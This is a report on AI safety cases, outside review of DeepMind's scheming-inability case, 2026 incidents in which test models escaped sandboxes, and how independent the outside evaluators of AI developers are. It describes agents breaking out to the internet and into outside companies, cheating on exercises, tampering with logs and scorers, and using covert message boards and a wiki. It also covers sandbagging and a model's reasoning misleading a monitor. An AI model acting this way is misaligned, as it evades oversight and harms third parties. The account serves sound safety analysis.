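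*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, to avoid adopting each other's opinions. Two of them later took one branch of the argument each, checked every step, and criticised each other's work. The team also mapped ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm, looked for counter-examples, and wrote three counter-cases. Following Leveson, they set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

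The reviewers had the most success against the first premise. DeepMind had supported it with the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind said its evidence for the claim was threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

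They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. Neither company needed stealth to cause this damage, because it had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

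The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind could also object that both incidents were accidents, and that companies watch more carefully for sabotage than for mistakes. But a saboteur could make the same change and pass it off as a mistake, so the CrowdStrike outage is still a problem for the claim.

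The reviewers were less harsh about the tests. They thought the results moderately supported the narrow conclusion that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They rated the support as weak for the conclusion DeepMind needed, which was that the model lacked the abilities in actual use. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests overlapped, so not all of their results were independent. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

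The team gave no probabilities because it thought any figures would be too subjective, but invented ones can show why sandbagging matters. Suppose that a model without the dangerous ability fails a test 95 percent of the time, and a model that has the ability and does its best fails 5 percent of the time. A failed test then divides the odds that the model has the ability by 19. If a capable model fails on purpose half the time, it fails 52.5 percent of the time overall, and a failed test, which would look the same to DeepMind, divides the odds by only about 1.8.

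### What the reviewers could not see

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and was able to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. They also could not tell who would use it. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with around 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers also lacked details of the human oversight the case relied on, and any hazard analysis or safety requirements that DeepMind might have prepared.

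The reviewers did not know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decisions or had written it only as a research exercise. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is reasonable for testing a method but harsh for a research paper.

Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped create Assurance 2.0, so their conclusion that the method worked well is not independent evidence for it. Some of their criticisms also amount to saying that DeepMind had not followed the notation they prefer. But the counter-examples, the missing information and their point about how long the case would remain valid do not depend on notation.

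DeepMind's rules assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, any model developed before the next scheduled tests would stay below it too. But some of the abilities that make a model stealthy or aware of its situation also make it a better product, so the company is trying to improve them. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what model behaviour would show that the case no longer held. An expiry date alone would not be enough, since a model might improve faster than planned.

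None of this showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument that included some of its own possible defeaters, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. They worried that criticism might discourage other companies from publishing.

### The objections from York

The reviewers' third counter-case was that a developer cannot justify deploying a dangerous system by testing only the finished product. Three researchers at the University of York had made this their main complaint in March 2026, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which compares AI models with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines, for example by checking what happens when a bird flies into one, but the test is one step among many. Their main reason to think an engine safe is the series of careful engineering decisions that went into it.

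The York researchers argue that most AI safety cases start when the model is finished. The developer tests it, fails to find a dangerous ability, and concludes that the model is safe to release. In other industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until the equipment goes out of service. For AI this might mean changing the training data so that a model learns less about chemical or biological weapons, or deciding not to build a more capable type of model because its reasoning would be harder for people to follow.

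They also object to how AI researchers borrow the reputation of safety cases. Both 2024 papers justify the idea partly by pointing out that nuclear power and other dangerous industries use it. Unless AI developers adopt the methods along with the name, this is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. In one AI template, for example, test results directly support the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument for why those results are enough.

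This criticism is fair, but the comparison with aircraft engines has limits. An engine designer knows what each part is for and can calculate the load on it. AI developers train a model and then have to find out what it can do, so they have less of the design evidence that the York researchers want. The researchers accept that AI is new but think most of the older lessons still apply, and they are probably right about the organisational ones. AI companies can still keep a list of hazards from the start of training and ask the people who run the model what worries them.

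Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are valuable at all. Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing them has bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what their writers wanted to say. They are right by the standards of their field, but the Nimrod's safety case was paper safety even though it came from an experienced manufacturer in an industry that knew those standards, so AI companies could easily produce paper safety too.

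### Which developers now require safety cases

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. OpenAI moved towards safety cases in the autumn of 2026, after a security incident in July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident involved the AI company Hugging Face.

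On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because the behaviour of each new generation of models is hard to predict, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

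The guidelines address several of the older objections. Because they apply during training, they partly address the complaint from York. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond to it. This is close to what Leveson asked for. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run, whereas the German army's codebreaking agency had no such power over the ciphers it tested.

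There must also be a plan to pause all affected training if a new problem, such as a security hole, invalidates the case. OpenAI described the list as initial guidelines, which it expected to revise and was still putting into practice.

OpenAI went further on 18 November, when *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. This makes the safety case part of the decision, which the reviewers of DeepMind's case had been unable to confirm was so for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The senior leaders who can veto training and the person who writes the dissent report still work for OpenAI, so the guidelines also call for the company's internal oversight bodies to see the safety case and for auditors to have enough access to check whether it is true.

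## 2026: Breaches of containment at AI companies

The July incident that pushed OpenAI towards safety cases began as a hacking test. The company was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, and had turned down their usual safeguards to see how much they could do. The models got out of their sandboxes onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the exercises. In its first account, published on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that such tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" (OpenAI, 2026).

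By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

### Early signs at OpenAI

The sandboxes had one permitted connection, to an internal service from which the models could install software. OpenAI had tested this arrangement before relying on it. It also meant most of its agents (models working through a task by themselves) to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff saw signs of trouble on four occasions:

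| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The people who later handled the July outage did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which they traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | An outage of the internal service, caused by heavy agent activity | The security team closed a known hole, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume |
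| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |

By 8 July agents in the restarted tests were back on the internet. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, where they could run their own code on 41 production servers, according to Axios. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them, and announced the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

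A convoy can change course for many innocent reasons, but if an agent reaches the internet from a sandbox that is supposed to prevent that, the sandbox has failed. OpenAI therefore had enough evidence in late May to give up the claim that these sandboxes were sealed, about seven weeks before it stopped the tests. But as in wartime Germany, different people had different parts of the evidence. Like the German army's repair of 1940, the July repair fixed the weaknesses that the staff knew about, on the assumption that the rest of the system was sound.

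In its July account, OpenAI said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the exercises, and that security had to keep pace with what models can do. It did not mention May or June. In August, OpenAI added that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and some had earned rewards for answers they got by cheating.

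The company also found 198 exercises, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. This supports the company's view that the agents went furthest beyond what they were allowed to do when they had no legitimate way to succeed.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on every exercise. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and also tried to tamper with logs.

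Until 19 July, OpenAI's staff had treated each sign as a local problem. By late August, the company was calling the incident a "warning shot". It had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It was also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These steps suggest that OpenAI had stopped trusting its general claim about containment, but only after another company's servers had been broken into.

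### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that nobody had noticed them, including Irregular, the company that built the tests, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach.

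In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and got into a database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

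The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They recorded a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had run. The three incidents it found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six, so a clean sample would have been almost no evidence that the tests were isolated. Trying to open an outside connection before each test would have been a much better check, and Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation every time.

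### What Claude believed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends). It argued that the models had been told they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was simulated. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model, the research model, had stopped by itself.

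Anthropic withdrew much of this on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Besides the open connection, it now blamed the models for biased reasoning, in which they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

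Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached showed the year as 2026. Real computers would have shown the same year, so this was no evidence either way. When outside security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

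Anthropic ran several experiments to find out how much of this was an honest mistake. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual results that the model had seen during the attack, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system. The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies presumably did not know that the instructions had ruled out internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation.

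In another experiment, which gives better evidence, Anthropic restarted the model partway through the transcript, with changes that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still went ahead with the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have made it less willing to attack.

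The research model's good behaviour was also less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from points in its transcript. The company now thinks the model may have stopped by luck.

The same reasoning could mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify them as harmless. When Anthropic removed those statements and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

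Anthropic also had some evidence before release. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. There were weak signs that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. The company now says leaving the exercises out was a mistake. The decision was defensible given how small the difference was, but the tests had never included the kind of situation that later went wrong, a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

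### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused its hacking tests while it built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave a sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks partners to confirm that each exercise can be solved and to write network limits as instructions. An order such as "You should not access the internet" remains clear even if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.

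The post also reports that automated monitors had flagged flawed training exercises, including some that rewarded cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, and the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

By September, Anthropic no longer claimed that its test environments were sealed or that its models had behaved about as well as anyone could expect. It still interprets the incidents fairly narrowly, as severe cases of known faults that are unlikely to arise in ordinary use. Some evidence supports this interpretation. All four incidents came from tests built by one partner, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four but no others as serious. Claude did the second stage of that search, so a shared blind spot is possible, although it did find the Mythos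 5 case.

### Tests by the British government, Meta and Google

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. OpenAI describes two, and in one of them the model used a credential that another company's agent had left in public view. AISI's testers had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports 19 attempted attacks by the two companies' models.

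Anthropic's July explanation relied on the models having been wrongly told that they had no internet access, so it does not easily account for the AISI case. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access, and the model still took unauthorised actions, although unclear limits may have played a part in both cases. Anthropic planned a separate assessment of the AISI transcripts, which its September report did not cover.

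Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had also broken into a real company's systems during testing. Google confirmed a similar problem in September, when the Indian Express reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. eWeek had already concluded from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases that the risk was systemic across the industry. Some of Anthropic's incidents were months old, and the company looked for them only because of OpenAI's, so the cluster of announcements doesn't mean that models suddenly became worse in July. Before then, the lack of reported breaches was poor evidence that containment worked, because companies were not searching hard enough to find them.

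### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new precautions, another research model escaped containment. It was training on search tasks, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, when it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports the company's admission that its safety case had rested on two assumptions: the model had no way to reach the live internet, and monitors would notice if it ever got there.

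The company stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system with further attacks. The pause lasted until 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

Nobody had reported serious harm from this incident, and OpenAI knew which gap the model had used. It could have closed the gap and carried on, as it had in early July. But because its safety case stated the assumption, one visit to a chatbot was enough to show it was false. OpenAI treated the breach as evidence against its containment in general, not just against one filter.

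Later tests supported that decision. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. If OpenAI had repaired only the September gap, it would probably not have found all of these.

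OpenAI has since moved its frontier training offline. DigiNotar made a similar change in 2011, when it stopped trying to list every false certificate and accepted only those it knew to be genuine. Keeping training off the live internet does not require finding every gap in a filter, though the offline environment can have gaps of its own.

### Who decides to stop a model

OpenAI's kill switch also failed during the September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a replacement, a central system of the same name that tracks models across the company's research computers. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself breaks down.

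But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene. A faster switch would have made no difference in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and decided not to stop the test, and the agents went on for another three weeks.

A rule that OpenAI adopted in August deals with this more directly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. In June, responders traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using the message board, so they could not honestly have called it a false alarm. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test if the alert counted as severe enough.

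The rule still depends on good monitors and honest reviewers. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the system during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. The monitors also rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which does not always reveal a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the model is not trying to hide what it is doing.

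OpenAI's November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, brings these controls together. The company now relies on containment during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and on further protection against misuse once the public can use it. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI monitors all internal use of models with tools, and that the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI had made a much stronger claim about sandboxes on 21 July.

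### The argument over the companies' response

In their defence, OpenAI and Anthropic can point to the long accounts they published, which included their own mistakes, and to the access they gave outside investigators. An academic quoted in Scientific American thought some companies might have been less forthcoming than OpenAI. The new precautions are also expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers.

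The disclosures seem unlikely to have been advertising, though some observers wondered whether they were, since a model that can break into companies is evidently powerful. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports this suspicion about Anthropic's July post. But in that post Anthropic emphasised that Claude had mostly exploited basic weaknesses such as bad passwords, and in September the company called its own models misaligned and admitted a training mistake.

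A more serious criticism is that OpenAI did not disclose everything promptly. In June some of its agents had used a German wiki as another message board, and one created a backup page when the site's administrator began deleting their posts. Outside researchers found the traces, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* accuses the company of keeping quiet about this while it dealt with the Hugging Face incident. The wiki incident did far less damage than the Hugging Face one, so it is consistent with OpenAI's statement in late July that it had found nothing else as severe. But it was evidence that agents were finding ways to communicate outside their sandboxes. OpenAI is now working on rules for disclosing such incidents.

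Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) quotes Robinson calling the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replying that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The resignations deserve some weight because both people gave up good jobs and knew things that outsiders do not. But their complaints were broad, and they do not show that a company misread any particular incident.

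In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the internal use of a model and explaining why, but thinks that people have "become numb" to misaligned models and now expect them. This is close to what Vaughan found at NASA, where engineers came to accept a familiar kind of damage that the space shuttle's design did not allow for, and kept launching. Anthropic's September report could be another example, because it describes the incidents as serious but reassures readers that they were not a new kind of misalignment.

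Disclosure shows that a company is willing to report what it finds, but not that it would find a breach in time. Hugging Face detected the intruders on its own servers before OpenAI knew about them. Anthropic's oldest incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and outsiders traced the wiki posts. The September pause is better evidence for the companies' case, because OpenAI acted before anyone reported serious harm, and its response covered much more than the flaw it had found.

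According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said in a recent post that its pause had hurt its competitive position, and that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. It proposed common rules under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. It did not say what those levels should be or how a developer would pass the check. Until such rules exist, a company that treats a breach as a one-off error can resume development sooner than one that doubts its whole system.

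The period an investigation covers matters for the same reason. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI defined the Hugging Face incident as running from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the signs its staff had missed in May and June. Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, covers transcripts from outside the dates of Anthropic's incidents.

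## 2025–2026: Who tests AI developers' safeguards, and how independent they are

Investigators who only get to see one week of records may do honest, skilful work and still miss what went wrong the month before. It therefore doesn't tell a reader much to hear that they were "independent". The word covers several separate questions, and an outsider can often find out the answer to each:

- Who chooses the testers and what they examine?
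- What can they see, and whom can they talk to?
- Who pays them?
- Do they need the developer's approval to publish?
- Can the developer delay the report or remove parts of it?
- Who has to answer the findings?

The German navy's communications service, which investigated its own cipher, would have done badly on nearly all of these criteria. But using testers from another company isn't enough either, because an outside auditor with a checklist could have ticked off most of DigiNotar's safeguards.

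A favourable report is weaker evidence when the developer controls whether reports are published. Suppose a competent tester clears 90 percent of sound safeguards and 20 percent of faulty ones. A favourable report then divides the odds that the safeguard is faulty by 4.5. If the developer quietly hires three such testers, who work independently of one another, and releases only the most favourable report, that report divides the odds by only about 2. This is because at least one of the three will clear a faulty safeguard about 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³), and a sound one almost always. A reader who doesn't know about the other two testers can't tell this report from one by a sole tester. Testers can reduce this problem by announcing their work before they start, because people will then notice if no report appears.

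Under OpenAI's older contracts, outside testers needed written approval for anything they wanted to publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from these contracts. The contract terms were also confidential, as were the outputs of unreleased models. OpenAI said that it checked reports for accuracy and confidential information, and that it had let several organisations publish. It offered to pay all its testers, whatever they found, and some declined the money. Readers would have had no way of knowing if OpenAI had withheld approval to hide a bad result, though it may never have done so.

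### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have Anthropic equipment, desks in its offices and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can, however, require them to redact some sensitive information.

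METR had already been studying since August how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

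METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information from the study, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where they depended on missing evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

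This is much better than a silent redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

METR's previous large assessment had faced less redaction. In February and March 2026 it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The autumn assessment went deeper into a single company's research, so more of what METR learned was commercially valuable. Closer access can make a report better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

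One partial remedy is for someone who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions to judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this in its March review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted report and assessed, among other things, how much had been removed and whether Anthropic's stated reasons were good.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on research speed. Anthropic refused. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter dated 4 December, accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for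 a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic said it was worried that competitors would read the report, which is a reason not to publish it but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that offers to read it in private.

METR has published criticism of Anthropic's safety evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

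In November METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider is useful here because a company has an obvious motive to decide that it hasn't reached a threshold.

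Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. A favourable report from one of these evaluators would deserve less weight than one from METR unless it stated what the evaluator could see and was free to say.

### OpenAI's four agreements

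Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three study the behaviour of AI models and how to oversee it, and Goodfire analyses the models' internal workings.

The terms for Apollo Research and Transluce are public in some detail and differ from METR's at Anthropic:

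| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (autumn 2026) | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Size | Six people; no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
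| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

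*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce is taking no fee. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. This is an improvement on the 2025 contracts, under which a tester could not even disclose the terms.

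The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in a model that only staff can use, it can't publish that finding.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also emphasises the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims are a well-chosen target because any of them could be false, and Apollo Research will get records that might show it.

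Apollo Research has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo Research cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent the publication of gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether evaluators can publish what they learn informally, which is the main benefit of working in the building.

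The evaluators may hear little from OpenAI's employees informally. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches them, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

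Internal messages would be useful to evaluators. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert about its agents and let the test continue. An evaluator could see the alert in the monitoring records, but would want to read the messages staff sent each other that day to find out why competent people dismissed it.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the agreement doesn't cover other runs. If METR found no misbehaviour, that would therefore be good evidence about this run but rather weak evidence about OpenAI's training in general.

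Goodfire has a different role, closer to a specialist supplier's than an auditor's, though its work may be excellent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

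### Four levels of assurance

A published list of terms still leaves readers to work out how much confidence a report deserves. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale for this. They want outside auditors, with secure access to confidential information, to verify what the leading AI companies claim about safety and security, much as accountants verify financial statements. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

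| Level | What an outsider could conclude | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system has the stated properties, if what the company told the auditors is true | Starting point for all frontier AI; matches the best practice of early 2026 |
| AAL-2 | The company as a whole manages its risks as it claims, with less need to take its word | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
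| AAL-3 | The same, with still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible; needs research |
| AAL-4 | The company is not deceiving its auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible; needs research |

On this scale, only the highest level of audit rules out serious deception, though most people would probably assume that any audit does. Nobody can carry out an audit at that level yet. At the lower levels, an auditor who relies on a company's logs has to assume that the company is honest and that nobody else has altered them. The intruder at DigiNotar tampered with the company's logs, and the agents in the July incident at OpenAI tried to tamper with theirs.

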